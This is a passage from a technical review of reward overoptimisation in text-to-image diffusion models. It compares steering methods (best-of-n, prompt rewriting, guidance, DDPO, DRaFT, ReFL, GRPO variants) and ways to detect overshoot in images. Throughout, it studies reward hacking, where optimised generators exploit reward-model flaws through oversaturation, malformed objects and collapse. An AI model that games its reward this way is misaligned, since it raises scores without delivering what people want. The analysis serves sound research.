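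In an **adversarial** failure, another agent with its own aims exploits the measure. A stock-image site might rank uploads by predicted score, and a seller might add a faint pixel pattern that raises it. Steering can find the same pattern, but a diffusion model under gradient descent has no rival aim, so in this scheme the failure counts as extremal or causal. The practical difference is that the seller will look for a new pattern after each correction.

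### Curves from language models

Gao and colleagues went beyond naming these effects and fitted formulas to them. They used two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins; in reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the score from their large "gold" reward model changed by

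- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

In these formulas, β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1).

The researchers found both forms by experimenting with the data, and the second can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the first using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

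The worked example gives a curve of the same kind. With the 400 irrelevant features included, the score rises by 8d and preference by 4d − d², so preference peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats. The score rises twice as fast as preference at first because half the optimisation effort goes into irrelevant features. The −d² term comes from the curvature in people's preferences. Gao and colleagues interpret their constants in much the same way, attributing the early gap to regressional effects and the eventual fall mostly to extremal ones. The match is limited, however, because the example uses the ideal form of reinforcement learning but yields the curve they found for best-of-n.

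Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Surprisingly, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a larger language model as for a smaller one.

That was in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues have since returned to the question with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, asking how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. They prove that the gain can't exceed

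σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. In their experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gain followed √ln M closely, with R² between about 0.95 and 0.99. This is very slow growth, because 500 times as many comparisons raise √ln M by only 40%.

The theory behind that formula assumes that the reward of each response is independent of the others, so labels carry no information about responses the raters didn't see. But people who like one picture of a misty forest will probably like another. A predictor can therefore do better on unlabelled images than the theory allows, and it can also be confidently wrong about them.

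In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found another decline in creative writing. They trained language models on the choices of smaller judge models, then used a larger judge to give the resulting stories Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a single number. With one small judge that wrote out its reasoning before choosing, the rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. With a judge of the same size that gave only its verdict, the rating peaked at 961.

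The reasoning judges had agreed with the large judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The researchers had trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, accuracy on familiar examples didn't show which judge was safer to optimise against, just as the straight line failed despite its 98% fit.

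Both later studies, like the first, used a model to judge text. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge matched readers' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, but nobody checked whether it matched them as often on the optimised stories. Even so, the rise and fall is well supported for learned judges of text.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof that, unless something restrains the optimisation, the best distribution of images puts all its probability on the single top-scoring image for each prompt. The proof assumes that the optimiser can choose any distribution of images, that it maximises only the average score, and that the score isn't flat around its highest point. If several images tie for the top score, any mixture of them is equally good.

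The paper derives this result using the calculus of variations, but it also follows from the fact that an average can't exceed the highest score in it. A generator whose pictures score from 6.0 to 6.9 can always raise its average by making more of the 6.9s. Jena and colleagues use the same argument against dropout, which switches off random parts of the predictor during optimisation. Averaging over the random choices gives another score, which also has a highest-scoring image.

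The proof correctly shows that a loss of variety is inevitable, and the paper defines reward hacking as that loss. But the proof doesn't involve true preference, so the lemma would hold even for a perfect predictor. If the score in the worked example were people's own preference, unrestrained optimisation would produce only pictures at x = 3, the ones they like best. Diversity would collapse while average preference reached its maximum of 9.

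Jena and colleagues argue against the view that reward hacking points to deficiencies in the reward. They are right about diversity, because an average over single pictures does not measure variety. A user who asks for four wolves and gets the same wolf four times may well be disappointed, even if that wolf would win every paired comparison. But deficiencies in the reward fully explain any fall in preference for individual pictures. Whether they cause such a fall depends on the kind of error, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's distinction between useless and harmful optimisation implies.

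The assumptions also describe an extreme that real training need not reach. Engineers stop after a limited number of steps, and a network can't represent every distribution. The lemma no longer applies with a KL penalty, and the steered pictures in the worked example keep a variance of 1 at every β in the table. Jena and colleagues offer the proof as a reason to restrain the optimisation. Their experiments support this, since variety dropped sharply even when they trained only a small set of added parameters. They also noticed pictures turning cartoonish when the prompt specified a photo. This is closer to reward hacking, in the sense that the score rises through features people don't value, and the evidence for it comes from the pictures rather than the proof.

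### The case for going past the labels

People's preferences extend beyond any set of labelled examples. In experiments on learning, psychologists have observed an effect called peak shift, in which an animal trained to respond to one stimulus and ignore a similar one often responds most strongly to an unfamiliar stimulus that differs even more from the ignored one. A pigeon fed for pecking at a green light, but not at a yellower one, tends to peck most at a light slightly bluer than the green. Some writers on art use this effect to explain why viewers respond more strongly to a caricature, which exaggerates whatever sets a face apart from the average, than to an accurate portrait.

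If taste in pictures works similarly, the best images may lie beyond anything the raters saw, as the picture at x = 3 does. Steering towards them would then be a way of finding out what people like, and a rule against leaving the labelled range would be a mistake. But the pigeon's pecking peaks and then falls as the light gets bluer still, whereas a linear score keeps rising. Peak shift therefore supports the step from 2 to 3 but not the step from 3 to 5. Findings about pigeons and coloured lights also may not apply to people and finished pictures.

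Li and colleagues give a more formal argument. They point out that a steered generator must both interpolate and extrapolate, staying realistic while aiming for rewards higher than those in its data. For a generator that takes the desired reward as an input, they prove that the pictures stay close to the realistic subspace. When the true reward is linear within that subspace, they also prove that the shortfall from the desired reward shrinks as the number of labels grows. This second result depends heavily on linearity, which makes the reward's slope the same outside the labelled range as inside it. Any smooth preference is close to linear over a short distance, so the theory is most believable for modest steps.

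The fitted weight can be large even when increasing x further would lower preference. A steep slope suggests that most of the labels lie on the near side of the peak. With labels at x = 2, 3 and 4, the preferences are 8, 9 and 8, so the fitted slope is 0 and steering would leave the lighting unchanged. With labels at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the fitted line is 2 + 2x, which still slopes upwards at x = 4 although preference peaks at 3. Every step beyond 4 would then raise the score and lower preference. The line is already wrong at x = 4, where it gives 10 and the raters gave 8.

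## Choosing how to steer the generator

A linear score keeps rising long after preference has peaked, so how strongly a method optimises the score matters as much as how fast it works. The gentler methods don't change the generator's weights, but they use extra computation for every image. The stronger methods change the weights once, after which each image takes no more computation than before.

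### Keeping the best of several images

For images, best-of-n sampling means running the sampler from n different starting noises and keeping the highest-scoring image. It needs no training. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) treats best-of-n as the simplest search for good starting noise and measures its compute in calls to the denoising network. At 50 steps per image, the best of 16 takes 800 calls instead of 50. Scoring adds very little time. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) reports 19 milliseconds per image for an aesthetic scorer, against nearly 800 for a large vision-language model used as the judge.

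The KL divergence follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the base model's images that a given image outscores. For a random image, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the winner of n, the density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 images must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density among winners, and ln u averages −1/n among them, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

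For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. The formula assumes that no two images get the same score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) reports that a simpler estimate, about ln n when each image is rare, is too high by (n − 1)/n.

Selection makes no image more than n times as likely as before, so with n = 16, a flaw that appears in one base image in 10,000 can appear in at most one in 625 selected images. In the invented lighting example, choosing the best of 16 raises average drama from 1 to 2.8 and average preference from 4 to about 8.6. This is better than the 8 available from the best KL penalty because the selected images also vary less. Choosing the best of 1,000 overshoots, but average preference only falls to about 7.3.

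A softer version picks one of the n images at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/λ). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the distribution of the chosen image approaches the exponentially tilted distribution as n grows. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With 16 images, this bound is 0.09 nats for λ = 0.5 but 2.3 nats for λ = 0.2, so a stronger tilt needs many more images for the same guarantee.

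*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* uses the term "verifier hacking" for selecting images that match the scorer's biases. For example, an aesthetic scorer can rank a more appealing image higher even if it misses details of the prompt.

### Rewriting the prompt

An engineer can also search for a prompt that scores well. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, tried various prompts and kept the one with the best aesthetic score. It described a "stunning beautiful oil painting" of the animal, with cinematic lighting and golden hour light. Once found, such a prompt requires no extra computation to use. Clark and colleagues also mention earlier work by Hao and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to improve prompts automatically.

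Words control only broad features, so changing the prompt can't easily exploit a predictor's tendency to overrate some faint texture, but it can still change the images a lot. Suppose the base model produces an oil painting once in 1,000 images when the prompt is just "wolf". A prompt that always produces oil paintings then shifts the distribution of images by at least ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than picking the best of 1,000 images would shift it. The advantage is that anyone can read the new prompt and see what is different.

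### Guiding the sampler and optimising the noise

Guidance uses the predictor's gradient, meaning how the score would change with each small change to the image, while the picture is still forming. In its original form, classifier guidance, it needs a predictor that can score noisy images, and the LAION predictor learned from clean ones. Universal guidance gets round this as follows:

1. At each step, the network estimates the finished image from the current noisy one.
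2. The predictor scores that estimate.
3. The sampler nudges the noisy picture in the direction that would raise the score, then carries on.

Early estimates are blurry, as Clark and colleagues point out, so the predictor still has to score images unlike those it was trained on. Black and colleagues tried universal guidance on the prompt "wolf" and raised the average score from 5.95 to 6.14. Each image took almost two minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, instead of four seconds. They used the settings recommended for style transfer, and better tuning might have helped.

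Even so, best-of-n looks like a better use of the time. Two minutes is enough for about 30 ordinary images. The standard error of 0.03 over 50 wolves implies a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for single images. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 30 would average about 6.4.

Noise optimisation leaves the sampler unchanged and adjusts the random noise it starts from. DOODL, a method by Wallace and colleagues, generates an image, traces the score's gradient back through every denoising step to the starting noise, changes the noise and repeats. Clark and colleagues ran 20 rounds of this, rescaling the noise after each to keep it at a normal size. This made generation about 60 times slower, and the optimisation has to be repeated for every prompt.

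Optimising the noise applies more pressure than best-of-n, although neither method changes the generator's weights. This is because optimisation can construct a noise that the sampler would practically never draw, instead of only choosing among those it has drawn. Each round of optimisation takes much less compute on one-step generators like those in the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues.

### Reinforcement learning: DDPO

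Black and colleagues' method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), changes the generator's weights. Reinforcement learning normally makes successful outputs more probable, but nobody can calculate exactly how probable a finished image is under a diffusion model. DDPO therefore treats denoising as a chain of decisions. Each decision is the next picture, xₜ₋₁, given the prompt c, the time t and the current noisy picture xₜ. The sampler draws xₜ₋₁ from a normal distribution around the network's prediction, so the probability of each decision is easy to calculate. The only reward is the score r of the finished image, x₀.

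The gradient of the average score with respect to the weights is then the average, over many generated images, of

r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

Each term in the sum is the change in the weights that would make one decision more likely. Multiplying it by the image's score gives more influence to the decisions behind high-scoring images. The method needs only a number from the predictor, so it works equally well with a file size or a person's rating.

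One round of training goes like this:

1. The generator makes 256 images and stores every intermediate picture.
2. The predictor scores them. The program subtracts the running average for each prompt and divides by the running standard deviation, so that a wolf competes with other wolves and not with butterflies.
3. The program splits the images into four batches and updates the weights after each. From the second batch on, the images come from a slightly outdated generator, so each decision's term is multiplied by the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one.
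4. Clipping limits the update. Once ρ has moved more than 0.0001 from 1 in the rewarded direction, that decision stops contributing.

The limit is very small compared with other uses of reinforcement learning. Even if all 50 decisions behind an image reached it, their ratios would multiply to only about 1.005. But clipping limits each round separately, and the next round starts from the new weights. Black and colleagues used 50,000 images over about 200 rounds, which took four hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

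"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" also compares DDPO with a simpler related method, reward-weighted regression. This method repeats the generator's ordinary training on its own images, and either weights each image by exp(βr) or keeps only the best tenth. Both forms raised the score less than DDPO did.

### Passing the gradient back through sampling

The predictor's gradient shows how the score would change with a small change to each pixel value, which the score alone doesn't show. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 of these values. The chain rule can then be applied back through the denoising steps to find how the score depends on the generator's weights.

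The obstacle is memory, because the computer must store the intermediate results of every step. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, report that this takes about one terabyte for Stable Diffusion. Two techniques together reduce the total to about 15 gigabytes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small addition, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx, where A and B are thin matrices. This leaves about 800,000 numbers to train instead of 800 million and halves the memory. Gradient checkpointing discards most intermediate results and recalculates them when needed.

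DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, generates an image in 50 steps, scores it, passes the score's gradient back through all 50 steps and updates the LoRA weights. Its variants shorten the backward pass. DRaFT-K goes back through only the last K steps. DRaFT-LV makes two slightly noisy versions of the finished image, denoises each in one step and sums the gradients. It learns about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for roughly 10% more computation.

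ReFL, which Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, stops sampling at a random point near the end. It estimates the clean image in one jump and passes the gradient through that jump alone. Clark and colleagues compared these methods using HPSv2, the second version of the HPS reward model, both as the target and as the measure:

| Method | Steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 score |
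|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.270 |
| DRaFT | 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-10 | 10 | 0.343 |
| ReFL | 1, from a random late point | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1 | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-5 | 5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-LV | 1, repeated with new noise | 0.354 |

Surprisingly, the full gradient does worst. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grow explosively as they pass through more steps, and that beyond 30 steps their direction is almost unrelated to that of the one-step gradient. A one-step gradient can still alter the whole picture because the generator uses the same weights at every step. In their tests, the trained weights had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps before the images changed substantially.

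Prabhudesai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about short gradients. Their method, AlignProp, picks K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. It scored 3.30 on HPSv2, which they appear to report multiplied by ten, against 3.14 with K fixed at 10 and 2.91 with K fixed at 1. But Clark and colleagues got the equivalent of 3.47 with K = 1, so the one-step version in the AlignProp comparison was probably undertrained or poorly tuned. Together, the two papers don't show whether long or short gradients are better in general.

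### How much faster is the gradient?

Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO on the LAION predictor, using the same 45 animal prompts as Black and colleagues. The original DDPO implementation of the aesthetic reward had a bug, so Black reran the experiment and supplied corrected results, in which DDPO scored 7.4 after 50,000 queries to the predictor. Clark and colleagues report that their approach maximises the score more than 200 times faster. Taken literally, that means fewer than 250 queries, or about 60 updates with their batches of four images.

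The number of queries does not determine training time, which Prabhudesai and colleagues measured for AlignProp and DDPO on the same four A100 GPUs. AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes and DDPO in about 23 hours, a factor of nearly 30. This comparison used a different reward model, and in both papers the researchers compared their own method with a rival. A large advantage still seems certain, given how much more information each scored image provides.

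AlignProp also reached a higher aesthetic score on the animals it trained on (8.94) than DDPO (7.18), reward-weighted regression (6.21) or the base model (5.73). These figures measure how well each method optimises the aesthetic score. The AlignProp paper warns that images can stop matching their prompts when training pushes that score too high.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning has returned since then, mostly as variants of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a technique from language models. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. The generator makes a group of images for each prompt. The algorithm converts each image's score into an advantage, typically by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes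 the denoising decisions behind the higher-scoring images more likely, usually while keeping the generator close to the base model.

Four wolf images with scores of 5.8, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.5 have advantages of about −1.2, −0.4, 0 and 1.6. DDPO's running average for each prompt does a similar job, so the change is smaller than the new name suggests. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also amplify noise in the predictor's scores. If the four scores are 6.50, 6.50, 6.51 and 6.51, the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the update is about as strong as before, although a difference of 0.01 is very unlikely to matter to a viewer.

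Many newer generators are flow-matching models, whose samplers usually add no randomness after the starting noise. Each step has only one possible outcome, so reinforcement learning has no alternatives to compare. Flow-GRPO adds randomness to the steps while preserving the distribution of pictures at each noise level. It also uses fewer denoising steps in training than in normal use, which reduces computation. DanceGRPO applies the same approach to diffusion and flow models for images and video, including Stable Diffusion, FLUX and HunyuanVideo.

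Two later variants are meant to use computation more efficiently. In BranchGRPO, several images share their early steps and then branch, so a difference in the results can be traced to a particular branch. AEGPO allocates more attempts to the prompts and denoising steps where the network's attention is most spread out.

The rewards have changed as well. DanceGRPO's rewards cover how images and video look, agreement with the text, quality of motion and simple yes-or-no feedback. Flow-GRPO's rewards cover composition, legible lettering and human preference. Clark and colleagues had already combined rewards in 2023, when they trained one large model on PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION score with weights of 10, 2 and 0.05. The weights differ so much partly because the three gradients have very different sizes, so the weights don't indicate how much each reward influenced the result.

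### Do gradients make reward hacking worse?

A common worry is that a method with access to the predictor's gradient will find the predictor's flaws more easily. Hong and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis and attribute it to a paper they call "RL Diffusion", apparently *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024). The evidence in that paper's appendix is a set of example images. ReFL raised the ImageReward score quickly and produced over-detailed pictures with fine-grained noise. This shows that ReFL can hack a reward, but not that reinforcement learning would have hacked it less at the same score.

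Reinforcement learning can hack a reward. The lettering above the turtles in Black and colleagues' images appeared without any gradient from the vision-language model. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward and used the LAION predictor as an outside check. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the LAION score began to drop within 25,000 queries. Hong and colleagues found that generators trained with reinforcement learning exploited a wide range of rewards, and Jena and colleagues consider both families of methods vulnerable.

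The mathematics also casts doubt on a simple version of the claim, because the policy gradient and the full backpropagated gradient both estimate the slope of the average score if the sampler and weights are the same. In the earlier example, the predictor gives a weight of 4 to lighting and 0.2 to each of 400 irrelevant features. An exact gradient pushes each irrelevant feature by 0.2. A policy gradient from 256 images estimates that push with an error of about 0.35, so it gets the direction wrong more than a quarter of the time. The average push is still 0.2, so the noise slows learning but doesn't filter out the irrelevant features, and across all 400 of them the generator drifts just as surely.

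The claim is more plausible for flaws that random sampling hardly ever finds. For example, a faint pattern might raise the score only when it lines up exactly with the texture of a particular picture. Perhaps none of 256 random images has it, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. But the gradient shows how to change each pixel to create it. ReFL's fine-grained noise could be an example.

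It could also result from truncating backpropagation. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off their trained weights at different stages of sampling and found that early steps mainly affect content, while late steps mainly affect fine detail. A method that learns only from late steps may therefore favour texture. But full backpropagation also failed, with the generator collapsing to a single image within two passes through the training prompts.

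Other explanations of reward hacking don't depend on the gradient. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes it to applying the same final reward to every denoising step, which reinforcement learning usually does too. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* points out that prompts have different maximum scores, but earlier methods, including DRaFT, used one constant for all prompts.

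Differences in speed confound most comparisons between methods. After the same number of updates, a gradient method has usually reached a much higher score, so if its images are worse, the cause may be more optimisation rather than the method itself. More optimisation may also explain better images. When Prabhudesai and colleagues asked people which of two images had better quality, people chose AlignProp's over DDPO's 82% of the time. But AlignProp had also reached a higher HPSv2 score, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of steering.

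A fair test would train the gradient and reinforcement learning methods from the same base model, with the same prompts and LoRA layers, and save the weights often. It would then match saved versions from the two methods at several average scores, say 6.3, 6.6 and 6.9. People would compare images for the same prompt without knowing which method made them. A win rate near 50% at every score would mean that gradients only reach the same image quality faster. If reinforcement learning won more often as the score rose, that would support the hypothesis. With 1,000 independent votes at each score, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect a win rate of 55%.

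Lamba and colleagues describe a roughly similar result within reinforcement learning. TDPO-R, a method that takes account of the order of the denoising steps, produced images that people rated higher for the same gain in reward. This suggests that the method used to reach a score can affect how people rate the images. Clark, Black, Prabhudesai and their colleagues did not compare gradient methods with reinforcement learning in this way, so for now the claim that gradients are worse is a reasonable suspicion, with better evidence for one method, ReFL, than for gradients in general.

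### What speaks for each method

Best-of-n is the sensible place to start, partly because it tests the predictor with little compute. If people don't prefer the highest-scoring of 16 images to a random one from the same generator, there is little reason to train on that score. Best-of-n also suits projects that need only a few pictures or use a generator whose weights are unavailable. Prompt rewriting also needs little compute and no access to the weights, and is the better choice when words can describe the desired change.

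Training compares better with selection as more images are needed. DDPO's wolf images scored 6.63 on average, about three standard deviations above the base model's average. By the same rough calculation as before, reaching that average by selection would take about 1,000 images for every one kept, though rounding in the published error allows anything from 200 to 10,000. DDPO needed 20,000 scored images. Counting only image generation, training would therefore start to take less work than selection somewhere between the second kept image and the hundredth.

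Guidance and noise optimisation are harder to justify for a slow diffusion model, because they take as much compute as generating dozens of images and can also exploit the predictor's gradient, raising the score without improving the image. They make more sense with one-step generators, or for a single important picture that someone will inspect.

Reinforcement learning is the natural option when the score has no usable gradient, as with human ratings or a commercial model that returns only a number. When the gradient is available, as it is for the LAION predictor, DRaFT-LV and similar methods take much less compute. Because they are faster, they need more frequent checks. An engineer who saves the weights every 1,000 images would have fifty versions to inspect by the time DDPO reached a score of 7.4, but a method 200 times faster could pass that score before the first save.

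## Recognising overshoot in the images

The score keeps rising during an overshoot, so an engineer has to look for the overshoot in the images. It helps to choose a set of prompts and starting noises before training, and to generate images from them with every saved version of the model. Any difference between two versions then comes from training, not chance. Black and colleagues show some of their runs this way, following one prompt and one random seed through training.

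### The usual course of a run

The images tend to improve early on, as Clark and colleagues observed in their runs on the LAION score. If the improvement is real, measures that the engineer isn't optimising should rise too.

Then the style changes, as when DDPO's naturalistic animals became drawings. In one of Clark and colleagues' generators, trained on a mixture of three rewards, the new style had begun to override the prompt. The generator produced richly detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

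Further training produces unwanted features, which depend on the reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes gigantic lettering from generators rewarded for legible text, and images that don't follow complex instructions. When Clark and colleagues rewarded a generator for images that were hard to compress, which favours busy texture, it drew an octopus with more than eight arms.

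Eventually, the images lose variety or content. Clark and colleagues' runs on the LAION score ended with very similar, high-scoring images, even when they switched off 95% of the predictor's units at random during training. When Black and colleagues rewarded large file sizes, the generator ended up producing noise. These changes can overlap or occur in a different order.

Published samples may make overshoot look milder than it is. Black and colleagues hand-picked the last version of the model before the images began to deteriorate, and took their sample pictures from it, including the drawings of animals. They warn on their project page that optimising any objective eventually destroys the content, but they illustrate the damage with rewards for file size, not with the aesthetic score.

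Better evidence about the aesthetic score comes from *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on it with several methods. As DRaFT and ReFL pushed the score up, the images became much less varied and matched the prompt much less closely. DDPO never reached a comparable score, so the experiment can't show whether its images would have deteriorated less at that level.

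Overshoot also occurs in stronger generators. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) optimised FLUX.2-dev, a recent open generator, against PickScore and against their own reward model, trained on about five million human votes. In both cases the reward kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then declined. They also noticed garbled text that no prompt had requested, and a drift towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. DDPO's images had drifted the opposite way, so no particular style is a reliable sign of overshoot.

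### Four rewards on one generator

Hong and colleagues followed many more measures through training. Their generator was Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that builds an image from a sequence of discrete pieces instead of denoising it. They trained it by reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps on the same prompts with each of four rewards:

- HPS, the model of human preference
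- Grounding DINO, an object detector, which checks whether the objects in the prompt are there
- HPS and Grounding DINO together
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt

Each reward mostly improved the measures most like it. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but worsened object detection and agreement with the prompt. Training on the detector or on ORM raised that reward's own score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains. Three broader measures, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any reward.

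The HPS run broke down earliest. Its measures began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps, and Hong and colleagues' graphs for it stop there. Until then the aesthetic score rose along with HPS, so an engineer using the aesthetic score as an outside check would have been reassured, even though the detector and ORM already indicated a problem.

A second predictor is a useful check only if it has different blind spots from the first, and many don't. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and tested on PickScore as a rough measure of overoptimisation, but both predictors are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP model. In a related test, training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score by 0.018, while training on HPSv2 by the same method raised it by 0.077. Most of the larger gain therefore seems specific to HPSv2, though some of it could be real quality that PickScore doesn't measure.

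In Hong and colleagues' runs, HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and adding the detector didn't fix this. The detector and ORM produced plain scenes centred on one object, with less variety and realism. Under all four rewards, the generator made malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

### Do the predictors notice malformed objects?

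Hong and colleagues compared predictors on the 202 human-annotated pairs of sound and flawed images introduced earlier. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Predictor | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
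| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Chance would typically shift the number of correct answers by about 7 either way, so HPS is no better than guessing. The aesthetic score gets 17 fewer right than guessing would, which is hard to attribute to chance, so it seems to favour the flawed version on images like these. Perhaps the flawed images in the set have richer colours or busier scenes, but the counts aren't enough to confirm that.

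The accuracy column counts ties as errors, but ties and wrong rankings affect steering differently. Grounding DINO's low accuracy comes mostly from ties. It gives both images the same score in 143 pairs and ranks them correctly in 46 of the other 59. A flaw that leaves the score unchanged is neither rewarded nor penalised during optimisation. The aesthetic score never ties and ranks the flawed image higher in more than half of the pairs, so optimising for it tends to reward such flaws.

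ArtifactReward, at the bottom of the table, is Hong and colleagues' own detector. They asked Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts, and used the probabilities of its two possible answers:

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the image scores 0.75. The researchers didn't retrain the model. They improved the wording of the question instead, using about 200 labelled images:

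1. The model answers the question for the labelled images, and the program collects its mistakes.
2. A language model reads a sample of the mistakes, explains what went wrong and rewrites the question.
3. The program tests the new versions on the labelled images, keeps the best few and repeats the process.

One resulting question is about irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. This instruction matters in an aesthetic run, where a detector might otherwise flag every drawing for being unrealistic. Hong and colleagues don't say whether the images used for tuning overlap with the 202 pairs. If they do, 80% is probably too high an estimate for new images.

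ArtifactReward scores didn't rise meaningfully in any run with the existing rewards. This is good evidence that those rewards don't remove malformed objects, but weaker evidence that they cause them, because a base model can also draw a malformed tennis racket.

### The result that complicates the story

Hong and colleagues also tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some world knowledge. For "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", for example, the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, rated how well each image fitted the prompt (consistency), how realistic it was and how good it looked. The experiment covered two sizes of Janus-Pro, with about one billion and seven billion parameters.

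| Generator | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, base | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 1B, trained on HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 1B, trained on HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 7B, base | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7B, trained on HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 7B, trained on HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The smaller generator improved on all three measures after training on HPS, the reward that led to the oversaturated pictures and the collapse. So a run can show clear signs of reward hacking and still improve the images on average, at least as judged by GPT-4o. The benchmark results may come from a version saved before the collapse, but the paper doesn't state which version the researchers tested.

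With the larger generator, HPS training raised aesthetics and lowered the other two measures. The smaller base model may have been poor enough that almost any push towards attractive pictures helped, while the larger one already made better images, which were easier to make worse. Two generators are too few to establish this. The larger generator improved on all three measures when Hong and colleagues trained it on HPS and the detector together.

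Other automatic evaluations were less favourable to HPS. EvalAlign, a multimodal model fine-tuned on human annotations, rates how faithful an image is to reality. Its score fell slightly after HPS training, from 0.764 to 0.757 for the smaller generator and from 0.869 to 0.854 for the larger. Nobody asked people to compare the trained generators with their base models, so it is unclear whether viewers' judgements would match GPT-4o's or EvalAlign's.

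Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised GPT-4o's realism rating at both sizes and lowered its aesthetic rating. Hong and colleagues see the lower aesthetic rating as an expected result of less exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o's aesthetic rating partly rewards the same oversaturation as HPS, and an engineer shouldn't rely on it to detect that fault. ArtifactReward is also no longer an independent measure of malformed objects once it is part of the training reward, though the rise in GPT-4o's realism rating gives some outside confirmation in this experiment.

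### Measuring lost content and lost variety

Kang and colleagues distinguish semantic collapse, in which the content of an image becomes unrecognisable, from diversity collapse. They measure semantic collapse with HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore, which compare an image with its prompt. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) uses ImageReward and CLIPScore, the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of image and text. These measures detect severe collapse, but HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore were trained on human preferences and also respond to how attractive an image is. They may still give a high score to an attractive picture that has lost one of the requested objects.

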